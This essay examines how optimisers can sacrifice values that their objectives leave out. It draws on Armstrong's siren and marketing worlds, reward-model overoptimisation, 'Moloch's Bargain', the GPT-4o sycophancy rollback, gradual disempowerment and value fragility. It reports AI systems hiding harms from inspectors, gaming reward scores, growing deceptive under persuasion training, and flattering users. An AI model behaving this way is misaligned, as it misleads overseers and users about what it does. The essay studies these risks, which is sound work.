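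Armstrong describes how such a world might win him over. At first it looks complicated and slightly wrong, but intriguing. The longer he studies it, the better he seems to understand his own values, including ones he had never been able to put into words, and he finds a satisfying answer to every doubt. Meanwhile, the AI has hidden the suffering at a level of detail that no human inspector could reach.

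The argument doesn't depend on a designer, because a search through *all* possible worlds will find such a world if it is possible. It will also find genuinely good worlds, and Armstrong considers the argument that these should be far more common, because a siren world needs both the misery and a vast apparatus to hide it.

But rarity doesn't help if the optimiser always picks the highest score, as marketing worlds illustrate. In the comments, Armstrong imagines a contest between two superintelligences. One has a population of independent, happy people whom it doesn't control. The other has human-like puppets that it can make do or appear to feel anything, without any outside observer being able to tell. An observer will rate both worlds on a scale that both superintelligences know. The one with the puppets should win, because it can adjust every detail to suit the scale, while the happy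 people have priorities other than demonstrating their happiness.

One commenter objected that looking at more worlds doesn't change the proportion of bad ones. Armstrong replied with an example in which one world in $10^{100}$ is acceptable and one in $10^{120}$ is a siren or marketing world. People draw some number of worlds at random and choose the one that ranks highest. If the draw includes a siren or marketing world, that world ranks highest. Otherwise an acceptable world does, if the draw includes one.

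| Worlds drawn | Chance of at least one acceptable world | Chance of at least one siren or marketing world |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{99}$ | 9.5% | 1 in $10^{21}$ |
| $10^{101}$ | 99.995% | 1 in $10^{19}$ |
| $10^{119}$ | practically certain | 9.5% |
| $10^{121}$ | practically certain | 99.995% |

Armstrong suggested drawing $10^{101}$ or $10^{102}$ worlds. The proportions among the worlds stay the same, but the result goes from almost certainly acceptable to almost certainly a siren or marketing world, because drawing just one such world is enough for it to get the highest score.

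The conclusion depends on invented numbers. If marketing worlds were more common than acceptable ones, no size of search would be safe. The illustration also assumes that people draw worlds at random. A capable optimiser would more likely work out what the inspectors respond to and build a world around it, in which case the rarity of such worlds wouldn't matter. Armstrong recognises this danger in his proposal to search only the outcomes of 25 yes-or-no decisions. If some of those decisions are about which AIs to switch on, he considers it crucial that none of those AIs is trying to satisfy the inspectors.

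A marketing world, optimised to impress its inspectors, is not necessarily terrible. One commenter argued that as a world approaches perfection, real improvements become harder to find, while exploiting a human bias stays about as easy as before. An optimiser would therefore switch from improving the world to improving the impression it makes. The commenter accepted that the result might still be very good, though not as good as the best possible world. How bad the result is depends on how much the optimiser can gain by sacrificing what the inspectors can't see.

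Another commenter doubted that anyone could search possible worlds, since nobody has the computing power to simulate even one. They thought an AI was more likely to market *itself* as friendly. Armstrong answered that people might ask an AI to simulate the consequences of a decision, then approve or reject the decision after a glance at the result, which would raise the same problem on a smaller scale.

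The two also discussed whether this is *overfitting*, the machine-learning term for a model that matches its training examples but fails on new ones. Armstrong thought it was close but technically different, because overfitting means fitting random noise, whereas a marketing world results from fitting the wrong target. The commenter then described how that could happen when people teach an AI by labelling examples as good. Every good example is also an example of something labelled good, so the AI could learn to produce either good things or the label, and the examples are consistent with both. More examples would average out noise but would not remove this ambiguity.

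### Training language models harder on a score

Researchers can measure some of these effects in language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges, so that they could check the "real" quality of any answer cheaply. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its judgements, then optimised a language model to score highly on the smaller models.

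One of their methods, *best-of-n*, is a literal search for the highest score. The language model writes $n$ answers, and the researchers keep the one that the smaller reward model rates highest. They found that the change in real quality closely followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are numbers that depend on the reward model. Real quality rises at first, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. If the formula continued to hold, the whole gain would be gone at twice that distance. Larger reward models delayed the decline.

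For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so each step along the curve takes many more answers than the last. If quality peaked at about 150 answers, it would take roughly 24 million to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning follows a somewhat different curve, but quality still rises and then falls. The experiment used small models judged by another model, but it showed that too much optimisation can reduce real quality as well as waste effort.

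El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked at what models give up when they compete for an audience. They trained language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that would win over simulated audiences, which another language model played. They then checked the texts for deception and other harmful content. Their headline results were:

| Setting | Gain in the target | What rose with it |
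|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The models became less truthful even when instructed to stay truthful. Training rewarded them for winning over the audience, and truthfulness evidently made that harder. Disinformation on social media nearly tripled, but the percentages are relative, so it may have started from a low level. The simulation also leaves out customers' ability to take their business elsewhere when they discover a lie, which might protect honesty in real life.

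In all three settings, the target was persuasion, as in a marketing world. The results therefore support Armstrong's claim about optimising how something looks more directly than any claim about optimising actual wealth or liberty.

Something similar happened in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

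In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

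OpenAI's routine evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update early seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the favourable results.

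## What happens when people are no longer needed

Much of the protection for unlisted values comes from rulers' and firms' need for workers who are healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. That protection lasts only while people are the cheapest way to get the work done.

Horses once had the same kind of protection. Americans fed, stabled and doctored about 26 million horses and mules in 1915, largely because farms and haulage depended on them. By 1960 tractors and lorries had taken over the work, and about 3 million animals remained. This happened even though nobody had set out to get rid of horses and tractors couldn't do everything a horse could.

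### A machine that replaces schooling

In the earlier twelve-unit society, wealth was production multiplied by education, and the optimiser spent 6 units of effort on each, for a wealth of 36. Now add machinery $m$, and let one unit of it do the work of $q$ units of education:

$$W = x\,(e + qm), \qquad x + e + m = 12$$

Friendship still adds nothing to wealth, so the optimiser still spends nothing on it. If $q = 2$, the optimiser cuts education from 6 to 0 and spends those 6 units on machinery, which raises wealth from 36 to 72. If $q = 0.5$, the same switch would reduce wealth to 18, so education stays at 6.

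The threshold is 1 because a unit of machinery takes as much effort as a unit of education. More generally, an optimiser drops a useful feature once something else can do everything that feature does for the target with fewer resources. If schooling also keeps the peace, the machinery has to do that too, or save enough to pay for the extra police. But the substitute needn't be better than what it replaces. A machine that is half as good as an educated worker and uses a tenth of the resources counts as $q = 5$, provided two of them can do the worker's job.

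One might object that machines work best alongside people who understand them. Replacing the bracket in the formula with $(\sqrt{e} + \sqrt{qm})^2$ allows for this, because it makes a mix of the two worth more than the same total of either alone.

| Units of education that one unit of machinery replaces ($q$) | Education the optimiser keeps | Wealth | Highest wealth with no education |
|---|---|---|---|
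| 0.5 | 4 | 54 | 18 |
| 2 | 2 | 108 | 72 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 3,636 | 3,600 |

Education now never falls to zero, but it shrinks as the machines improve. In the last row, the machines still work better with educated people around, but ending education altogether would cost the optimiser only 1% of its wealth.

A society with machinery can still avoid this outcome. Under the original formula with $q = 2$, it could keep all 6 units of education, put 4.5 into production and 1.5 into machinery, and reach a wealth of 40.5. It would be richer than before and just as well educated. But a wealth-maximiser used to have its own reason to keep the schools open, and keeping education at that level would now mean giving up 31.5 units of wealth.

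### Wealth without anyone to enjoy it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an extreme version of this idea. He imagines a society full of economic and technological marvels in which nobody is conscious, and calls it a "Disneyland without children". It could arise without anyone planning it. In an economy of digital minds, firms could split minds into separate functions, such as planning, arithmetic and negotiation, and buy each one from the cheapest supplier. Human minds combine these functions with play, affection and experience, but that may be the best arrangement only for brains made of neurons. Bostrom argues that people have no good reason to be confident that the most productive arrangement would include consciousness, though he doesn't predict that competition will remove it.

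In *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) quotes this passage and tries to explain why people might let such things happen. He describes the *multipolar trap*, a competition in which anyone can get ahead by sacrificing some other value. Those who refuse fall behind, so eventually everyone makes the sacrifice without gaining an advantage.

In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, they earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700. If one owner then switches his filter off, he earns $999 and the others earn $699. Each of them has the same reason to switch off theirs.

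No single optimiser is at work on the lake. Competition does the selecting, and clean water is what it leaves out. Alexander gives four reasons why this process hasn't already ground away everything people value:

- resources are sometimes plentiful enough that competition is mild
- physical limits make some sacrifices unprofitable
- some competitions reward pleasing people, as when firms need customers and politicians need votes
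- people can coordinate

Physical limits forced even slave owners to let their workers eat and sleep. Alexander expects technology to gradually remove these limits, and machines need neither food nor sleep. His remedy is a "Gardener", something powerful enough to stop the competition and optimise for human values instead. That would replace many competitors with one very capable optimiser, which could again sacrifice any value its objective omits.

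A reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, finds him too pessimistic and suggests that niceness can win if people are 95% selfish rather than 100%. So little concern for others wouldn't save the lake. Suppose each owner minds another farm losing a dollar as much as he minds losing 5 cents himself. Switching off his filter saves him $300 and costs him $1 in dirtier water and about $50 in guilt, so he still does it. He would have to value the others' dollars at about 30 cents each to leave it running. A little goodwill is enough only when people gain little by sacrificing a shared value. Fining polluters would work better, because fines deter even selfish people as long as somebody can enforce them.

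### How societies could come to need people less

Alexander's traps could arise at any time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a more specific argument about what AI might do to existing institutions. It argues that economies and governments serve people tolerably well mainly because they depend on people to function. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. So people do much of the producing, and their purchases decide much of what firms produce.

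People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and boycotting. But Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on the influence people have simply because they are needed, which is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. If AI does the work, both percentages could fall together, since most people get the money they spend by working.

States extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who will obey him. AI could make governments less dependent on people by providing tax revenue, surveillance and eventually soldiers. It could also help destructive ideologies last longer. Ideologies that ruin their followers tend to die out, but this would be less likely if AI systems could keep spreading them without human followers.

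Education could suffer early, because students and employers have less reason to spend years on a skill once they expect machines to take it over. People may then stop learning it before machines can do it well. Wages could be misleading in the meantime. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the first part of automation and collapse before it is complete, so anyone judging the danger by wages would be reassured until late in the process.

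If the economy no longer needs people, they could remain rich but have less and less say over what it does. In a more severe outcome, AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and many people couldn't afford necessities even though the economy appeared to be booming. Until now, a state that let everyone starve would have had no taxpayers and no army, which has kept states from neglecting basic needs entirely. An economy that ran without people would remove that safeguard.

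Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe incentives rather than measure them, so their argument gives little idea of how fast any of this would happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps improving without interruption. That assumption also matters in the twelve-unit society, where the wealth-maximiser keeps paying for schools if the machinery never gets past $q = 1$.

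### Governments that live off oil

Oil states are a partial precedent for governments that don't need their citizens' work. Oil can pay for a state without much taxation, and pumping it takes few workers. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Michael Ross (2001) examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil was associated with less democracy. He found tentative support for three explanations: governments with oil money keep people quiet with low taxes and generous spending, they build up their security forces, and fewer people move into the industrial and service jobs that tend to make a population push for political rights.

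Ross's later book, *The Oil Curse* (2012), reports that oil states were 50% more likely than other states to have autocratic rulers and more than twice as likely to have civil wars. Hundreds of studies had examined the question by the time he reviewed the field in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015), which concludes that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer, increases certain kinds of corruption and helps trigger conflict in poorer countries.

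Other researchers think the comparison between countries is misleading. *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), a post from New York University's Development Research Institute, describes two criticisms. One is that researchers often measure how much a country depends on oil rather than how much it has, and a country can become dependent because the rest of its economy has failed. Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte found that countries with abundant resources tend to have faster growth and better institutions, and that conflict and bad institutions lead to dependence.

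The other criticism is that oil countries have different histories and cultures, which could explain why they are less free. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, using data from 1800 to 2006, and found no sign that growing reliance on oil or minerals makes a country less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen answered in 2014 that such a long period hides a change. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. They found that oil did make a transition to democracy less likely after governments took over the industry. If they are right, this fits the substitution argument well, because oil frees a ruler from needing citizens only if the ruler gets the money.

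Michael Herb (2005) instead asked how democratic these countries would have been had they never found oil. They would have been poorer, and poor countries tend to be less democratic, so he estimated that oil's overall harm to democracy was close to zero. The benefits of wealth may have roughly offset the damage from rulers depending less on their people. AI could likewise make a country richer while making its government less dependent on its people, but the two effects might not balance.

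*Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* finds that in established producers like Russia, even very large swings in oil revenue make only a minor difference to freedom, which is evidence against the idea that rulers crack down whenever they have more money. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. The evidence suggests that oil helps existing autocrats stay in power, particularly since the 1970s, but it gives much less reason to think that a windfall turns established democracies into autocracies.

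Rulers who can do without taxes from their citizens don't all neglect those citizens either. Oil and gas fund the governments of both Qatar and Equatorial Guinea, but life expectancy is about 82 in Qatar and in the low sixties in Equatorial Guinea. Qatar's citizens live very comfortably, even though they are only about a tenth of its residents and foreigners do most of the work. A ruler who doesn't need people is able to neglect them, but doesn't necessarily have a reason to.

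The precedent of oil states may understate the problem with AI in one respect. An oil state still needs human soldiers, police, engineers and officials, any of whom can leave or refuse an order, whereas AI could replace them.

### Votes, property and values that compete badly

A natural reply is that people, unlike horses, have votes and property, and could use them to keep what they value even when nobody will pay for their work. If they own the machines, perhaps through pension funds, they can live on the profits, and their spending will still guide production. If a few people own the machines, everyone else can vote to tax them. Norway's government has saved its oil revenue in a national fund worth well over a trillion dollars, and Norwegian voters still decide who controls the fund.

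Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. Public payments could replace wages, but citizens would then depend on the state for income while the state no longer depended on them for revenue. Votes might still formally count while politicians relied on AI systems to draft laws and explain them. The owners of AI companies could also use their wealth to influence elections and public opinion. These are reasons to expect the protections to weaken, but not to assume that they will fail. Norway has kept them despite having one large source of income, oil, that most citizens have no part in producing.

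In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith predicts that human labour will eventually be wildly uncompetitive. But he distinguishes labour from the values that direct it and from the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard's work serves the parents' values. In the same way, AIs might do all the work while still serving human aims.

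Carlsmith's main concern is what happens after that. He asks whether people with good values could compete successfully with people or AIs with other values if everyone had AIs that did exactly what their owners wanted. The *strategy-stealing assumption*, which he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, implies that they could. Someone who wants a happy world can gather resources in the same way as someone who wants only paperclips, and the two need to differ only in how they use those resources.

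This could fail if some agents want resources only to expand. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", which value only growing and consuming as fast as possible. When they reach a galaxy, they might burn most of it to get to the next one 1% sooner. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else, even paperclips, would be at a disadvantage. Good agents may also be at a disadvantage because they won't lie, have fragile humans to protect, or take time to think.

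Carlsmith criticises Alexander's essay for not properly separating this problem from ordinary traps. The fish farmers all prefer a clean lake to a filthy one, so they have a reason to agree on rules. A locust has no reason to agree, because it wants to burn the galaxy. The obvious remedy is to prevent anyone from creating locusts, or to stop locusts from growing. Carlsmith is frightened by the control this would require, since it could bring tyranny or stagnation, but he still concludes that the best futures probably need a good deal of it.

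How bad a world of locusts would be depends, as with Bostrom's empty society, on whether intelligent minds must be conscious. Locusts have to be intelligent to build spaceships and outwit rivals. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, then consciousness would survive the competition, because there would be no more efficient unconscious substitute. Carlsmith treats this as an open question, but he is less hopeful about pleasure and about kindness to the weak, which seems easy to do without. The danger may also be smaller than the example suggests. One commenter on the talk put the chance that defenders have the advantage in space at about 80%, and estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would lose around 20% of the future's value.

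Carlsmith also remarks that liberal societies have competed well for only about a hundred years, and against few alternatives. The evidence that liberty and prosperity support each other comes largely from that period, throughout which economies relied on human labour.

### Whether this takes a genie

PhilosophyTutor would probably have objected that this credits the optimiser with far too much power. In the comments on *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, they complained that the scarcity argument needs a genie that can make the best possible car out of tissue paper and sticky notes as easily as out of proper materials. They argued that no such genie could exist in a plausible universe, and that any weaker optimiser would have to do extra work to separate values that normally go together.

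This answer works well against the suggestion of removing the air to speed up a brick-shaped car, but it is weaker against replacing workers with machines, because the extra work may be worthwhile.

Suppose that machinery with $q = 2$ first has to be invented, and that this uses up $R$ of the society's twelve units of effort. The optimiser divides what remains equally between production and machinery, for a wealth of

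$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}(12 - R)^2$$

This exceeds the old wealth of 36 only if $R$ is below about 3.5. If the invention takes 10 units and only the current year counts, the society keeps its schools, as PhilosophyTutor would expect. But the invention only has to be made once. With $R = 10$, wealth falls to 2 in the first year, then rises to 72 in every later year. The two-year total is 74, against 72 for a society that kept its schools and never built the machines. An optimiser that also counts the following year will therefore make the invention, even though it takes most of a year's effort.

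The link between wealth and education may break without any action by the optimiser. Companies develop machines that replace skilled workers because customers will pay for them, and this breaks the link as a by-product. Replacing people also doesn't require the genie-like AI that Armstrong had in mind, since a machine can take over one job at a time by being cheaper at each.

PhilosophyTutor's other objection was that a new society needs people's cooperation. People have to build the data centres, change the laws and hand over the jobs, and they could refuse. But each step may benefit whoever takes it. A firm that automates cuts its costs, its customers pay less, and its rivals have to follow, rather like the owners on the lake. Nobody has to agree to the result as a whole. People who cooperate now may also be unable to withdraw later. A strike works only if the employer needs the workers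 back, and soldiers can refuse an order only while the army needs soldiers.

Progress in AI up to 2026 affects these two objections unequally. AI systems can now do long stretches of programming and research with limited supervision, so an optimiser able to replace much skilled office work no longer looks implausible. Such an optimiser would still be far less powerful than a genie that can set every feature of a society at will. The progress therefore answers the objection about imagining too much power only for the parts of the argument that need cheap substitutes for human workers, though these make up most of it.

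It is a much weaker answer to the point about cooperation. People still build and repair the power stations, staff the police and the army, and decide which jobs to hand over to machines, so for now they can refuse to cooperate. Progress in software is weak evidence about how soon machines could do all this without them.

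## How much is lost when one value is missing

How much people lose when an optimiser drops one value depends on how much the others are worth without it. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case that the loss can be total. He claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail.

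He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures and purposes nobody alive today could understand, but he thinks it will exist only if something with the right values works to create it.

### The mind that never gets bored

Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost all human values but doesn't mind repetition. It might find one extremely good experience and replay it forever. Another mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything. It feels that it has made an important discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. In the reverse case, an optimiser makes real discoveries but nobody is conscious to enjoy them, much as in Bostrom's society, which has marvels but no consciousness. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this last case is possible.

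His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What people value has many dimensions.
2. Some of these are critical, meaning that a future without just one of them is worth almost nothing, however much it has of the rest.
3. An optimiser whose goals omit a critical value won't supply enough of it for other reasons.
4. The optimiser won't add the value later, because it judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has.
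5. So if the goals omit even one critical value, the future will be worth almost nothing.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that every value is critical, only that more than one is.

Yudkowsky argues that an efficient optimiser explores only as much as exploring improves its results. He is replying to the objection to step 3 that boredom is useful. Creatures that never tried anything new would miss better options, so perhaps any successful mind must dislike repetition. Suppose a mind will have a million experiences. The quality of each new one is random, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the mind can repeat any it has already had. If it must decide in advance how many to try, it gets the highest expected total by trying about 1,400, far fewer than people would want, and then repeating the best one for more than 99.8% of its existence.

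Step 2 is about people, and Yudkowsky supports it mainly with these examples, which will not persuade everyone. A hedonist, who thinks only the quality of experience matters, might consider an endless replay of the best possible experience close to ideal. Anyone who calls the replay worthless has to believe that an experience can lose its worth because of what surrounds it.

### Wholes that differ from the sum of their parts

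The English philosopher G. E. Moore defended a principle that allows this. He called a whole an *organic unity* when its value differs from the sum of the values its parts have by themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory* gives the example of someone enjoying another person's suffering. Moore thought that pleasure is always good in itself, but that pleasure in suffering forms a whole bad enough to outweigh that good.

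The philosopher Thomas Hurka distinguishes two versions of the principle in *Two Kinds of Organic Unity* (1998). Suppose a pleasure is worth 5 by itself, and taking that pleasure in someone's pain is worth −3, not counting the badness of the pain. On the *holistic* version, which was Moore's, the pleasure keeps its value of 5 and the combination adds −8. On the *conditionality* version, which Christine Korsgaard has defended, the pleasure is worth −3 in that setting, so the combination adds nothing. Hurka shows that the two versions can always give the same overall value.

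The endless replay can also be explained in two ways. Either each repetition still contains a good experience but the monotony of the whole cancels it out, or a good experience stops being good after enough repetitions. Both explanations are compatible with the same estimate of how much people have lost.

*Two Kinds of Holism about Values* sets out the choice more formally. *Additivism* is the view that a whole is worth the sum of its parts, and *invariabilism* is the view that a part has the same value wherever it occurs. Together they imply *atomism*, which rules out organic unities. The paper dismisses atomism as absurd. Moore rejects additivism, while the philosopher Jonathan Dancy rejects invariabilism, and the paper argues for Moore's view.

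*On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on the principle through a long discussion of *Schadenfreude*, or pleasure in other people's misfortune. If values simply add up, losing one takes away only what it was worth, so a value could be critical only if it made up nearly all of the total.

Pleasure and knowledge offer a closer parallel to Yudkowsky's examples. *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good* (Hurka 2019) discusses theories on which a person's good is a whole that combines a subjective state, such as pleasure, with an objective one, such as knowledge. Derek Parfit, Susan Wolf and Shelly Kagan are among those who have defended such theories. The false discovery has only the subjective half and the discovery nobody enjoys has only the objective half, so if neither half has value alone, both futures are worthless.

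But Moore's principle is only that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. That would still be true if each half kept 90% of its value on its own. So the principle makes Yudkowsky's step 2 possible, but it doesn't show that any value is critical. Showing that requires knowing how strongly the values interact.

### Three ways of combining ten values

Ten equally important values can each be scored from 0 (none at all) to 1 (as much as anyone could want). One rule averages the scores, another multiplies them, and a third counts only the lowest.

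| State of the ten values | Average | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0, nine at 1 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| All at 0.9 | 90% | 35% | 90% |
| One at 0.5, nine at 0.9 | 86% | 19% | 50% |
| All at 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |

Under the average, one missing value lowers the score as much as a slight shortage of every value. Under the product, one missing value reduces the total score to zero, and small shortages compound. Someone can accept one of these assumptions and reject the other. The lowest-value rule, for example, gives a score of zero when a value is missing, but 90% when every value is at 90%.

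The lowest-value rule also implies that only the worst value is worth improving. If all ten values are at 0.5, raising nine of them to 1 achieves nothing under this rule, whereas their product would rise from 0.1% to 50%. The rule seems too harsh, since people with little liberty still benefit from better health.

Yudkowsky claims that some values are critical and others aren't, which none of the three rules quite matches. Suppose three of the ten values are critical, and the future is worth the product of those three times the average of the other seven. An objective that omits one value at random, leaving it at zero and the rest at 1, then has a 30% chance of losing everything. Otherwise it loses a seventh. If it omits five at random, the chance of losing everything rises to about 92%. Under this rule, the number of values an objective includes matters less than whether it includes the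 critical ones.

Intermediate rules are possible too. Economists often use a formula like

$$V = \left(\frac{v_1^{\rho} + v_2^{\rho} + \dots + v_{10}^{\rho}}{10}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $\rho$ measures how well a large amount of one value makes up for a lack of another. At $\rho = 1$, this is the average. With one value missing and nine at 1, $V$ is 81% at $\rho = 0.5$, 59% at $\rho = 0.2$ and 35% at $\rho = 0.1$. It reaches zero only as $\rho$ falls to zero. So there is a lot of room between losing a tenth and losing everything.

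As $\rho$ approaches zero, the formula approaches the tenth root of the product. Taking a root doesn't change which of two futures is better, but it changes the scores, so a future with all ten values at 0.9 now gets 90% instead of 35%. To choose between those figures, one has to ask what gamble people would accept. A score of 35% means that they would be indifferent between having that future for certain and having a 35% chance of the ideal one, with nothing of value otherwise. (Taking logarithms has no effect on the order either, which is why the product ranks outcomes as the logarithmic example did when an optimiser emptied two of four features.)

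Judging futures by their average score limits the harm from leaving one value out, however powerful the optimiser is. Suppose there are ten scores, each between 0 and 1, and the objective adds up nine of them and divides by ten. It then understates the true average by a tenth of the missing score, which is at most 0.1. The future that maximises this objective can therefore have a true average at most 0.1 below that of the best available future.

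The loss has no such limit when values are multiplied. An objective that ignores boredom might give the endless replay a score of 1 while people give it 0. An objective that is nearly right about every possible future is safe to maximise. Omitting one value from a sum can leave the objective nearly right everywhere, but if people's values multiply, the omission makes it completely wrong about some futures. An optimiser will move towards those futures if eliminating the omitted value raises its score.

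### The product model in *No Easy Eutopia*

The product rule has become influential in discussions of the long-term future. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how easily humanity could reach a future nearly as good as the best it could feasibly achieve, if nobody seriously aims for it. They set the value of near-term extinction at 0 and of a best feasible future at 1, and use gambles to assign values to the futures in between. A *eutopia* scores above 0.9, and a *mostly-great* future above 0.5.

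Moorhouse and MacAskill start with a future that sounds hard to improve on, which they call *common-sense utopia*. A hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Most people would probably prefer a guarantee of this future to a 60% chance of something better and a 40% chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that intuition appealing but conclude that it is probably wrong.

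One of their reasons is that such a future could contain a serious flaw that its inhabitants never notice. It could treat digital minds as property, ban the most valuable experiences or consist of nearly identical lives. They suggest treating its value as the product of largely independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. On this view, a future of happy, free clones would fall far short of the ideal, and so would a future of diverse, happy beings engineered to be drones.

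Suppose we draw each factor at random between 0 and 1, and a future's score is the product of its factors. The expected average of the factors is 0.5 however many there are, but the expected product of $N$ factors is $2^{-N}$, or about 0.03 for five. With five factors, a future better than three-quarters of the others scores only 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48. Fewer than 2% of futures reach half the latter score. A single low factor can greatly reduce the product while the average stays high. For example, six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 but a product of 0.021. Without the 0.03, the product would be 0.71.

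These figures describe the model, not any actual future. Moorhouse and MacAskill also stress that a future scoring far below the best feasible one could still be wonderful in absolute terms. Yudkowsky makes the much stronger claim that nobody would mourn the loss of a future missing a critical value.

Their everyday example also implies a smaller loss than the product rule does. They describe someone whose life is going well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression, and suggest that this person's wellbeing may be closer to that of a typical life than to the best lives. That is a huge loss, but it leaves the person's wellbeing far above zero, so the example fits one of the intermediate rules better.

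MacAskill discussed the essay with critics in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025). One of them, Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, pointed out that if value depends on very many factors, people will get most of them wrong whatever they do. With a hundred independent factors, the expected value of the future is about one part in $10^{30}$. Perfecting one factor would double that and still leave practically nothing. Shulman concluded that most of the value at stake is in worlds where wealth, better reasoning and bargaining make many things go right together.

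MacAskill agreed that this would follow with a hundred factors but thought it might not with five. The right number of factors isn't obvious. The essay lists about thirteen kinds of mistake, any of which could lose most of the value, and says there are probably more. Thirteen independent factors would give an expected value of about 0.01%.

Moorhouse added in the same thread that correlation between the factors can greatly increase the expected value without raising any factor's average. If five factors always had the same score, the expected product would be 1/6, more than five times what it would be if they were independent. This could help PhilosophyTutor's "rising tide" argument, which claims that the things people value go together. The data from countries support that claim much better for nutrition and shelter than for liberty or clean air, and don't cover digital minds.

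Besides the product model, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider how value grows with resources. If it grows in proportion, a perfect society that fills only the Milky Way achieves about one part in 20 billion of what is possible. If value has an upper limit, the answer depends on how one combines good and bad things. If the limit applies to goods and bads separately, even a tiny proportion of bads can prevent a mostly-great future. Subtracting the bads from the goods before applying the limit makes a mostly-great future easier to achieve, but they find this view implausible, partly because a minute change in the balance could turn a future as bad as extinction into a eutopia.

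### Links in production and links in value

People on both sides of the dispute say that values depend on one another, but this can mean two things with opposite consequences. A link in *production*, like the one between schooling and wealth, gives an optimiser a reason to keep the unlisted value, so omitting it is less likely to matter. A link in *value* means that one is worth less to people without the other, as wealth might be to people who know nothing. This kind of link makes the omission matter more, and gives the optimiser no reason to keep the unlisted value.

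The orchard example can show both. The owner plants only for bananas, and people value the fruits either by adding the quantities or by multiplying them. The table gives the value of the harvest as a share of the highest value people could have had from the same land.

| Orchard | Apples and bananas the owner grows | Fruits valued by adding | Fruits valued by multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shelter | 0 and 10 | 100% | 0% |
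| Trees give shelter | 3 and 12.25 | 94% | 61% |
| Trees give shelter, and a wall is possible | 0 and 15.75 | 97% | 0% |

If total value is the sum of the fruits, people get nearly all the value they could have had, whatever the technology. If it is the product, they keep most of that value with shelter but then lose all of it with the wall, because the product is zero when any one fruit is missing.

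PhilosophyTutor's argument depends on links in how social values are produced, and Yudkowsky's depends on links in how much they are worth. Neither kind of link is evidence for the other. If liberty, health and friendship are worth little without one another, then we lose more by wrongly assuming that they come as a package, but the assumption is no more likely to be true.

Disagreements about value can also be hard to notice when the same resources promote several values. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss three theories of wellbeing: that it consists of good experiences, of getting what one wants, or of a list of goods that also includes things like knowledge and friendship. These theories currently give fairly similar advice about how to help people, because money, education and health serve all three. But it would matter enormously which theory is right if an advanced civilisation could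 design beings that live in constant bliss with no knowledge or friends, or beings with satisfied desires and hardly any pleasure.

### The case against fragility

The economist Robin Hanson has disagreed with Yudkowsky about this for years. In the original discussion of the essay, he asked whether the universe had been very lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky answered that people consider evolution's path fortunate because they judge it by the values it gave them. This explains why the outcome seems lucky to them, but it doesn't show how much they would value other outcomes.

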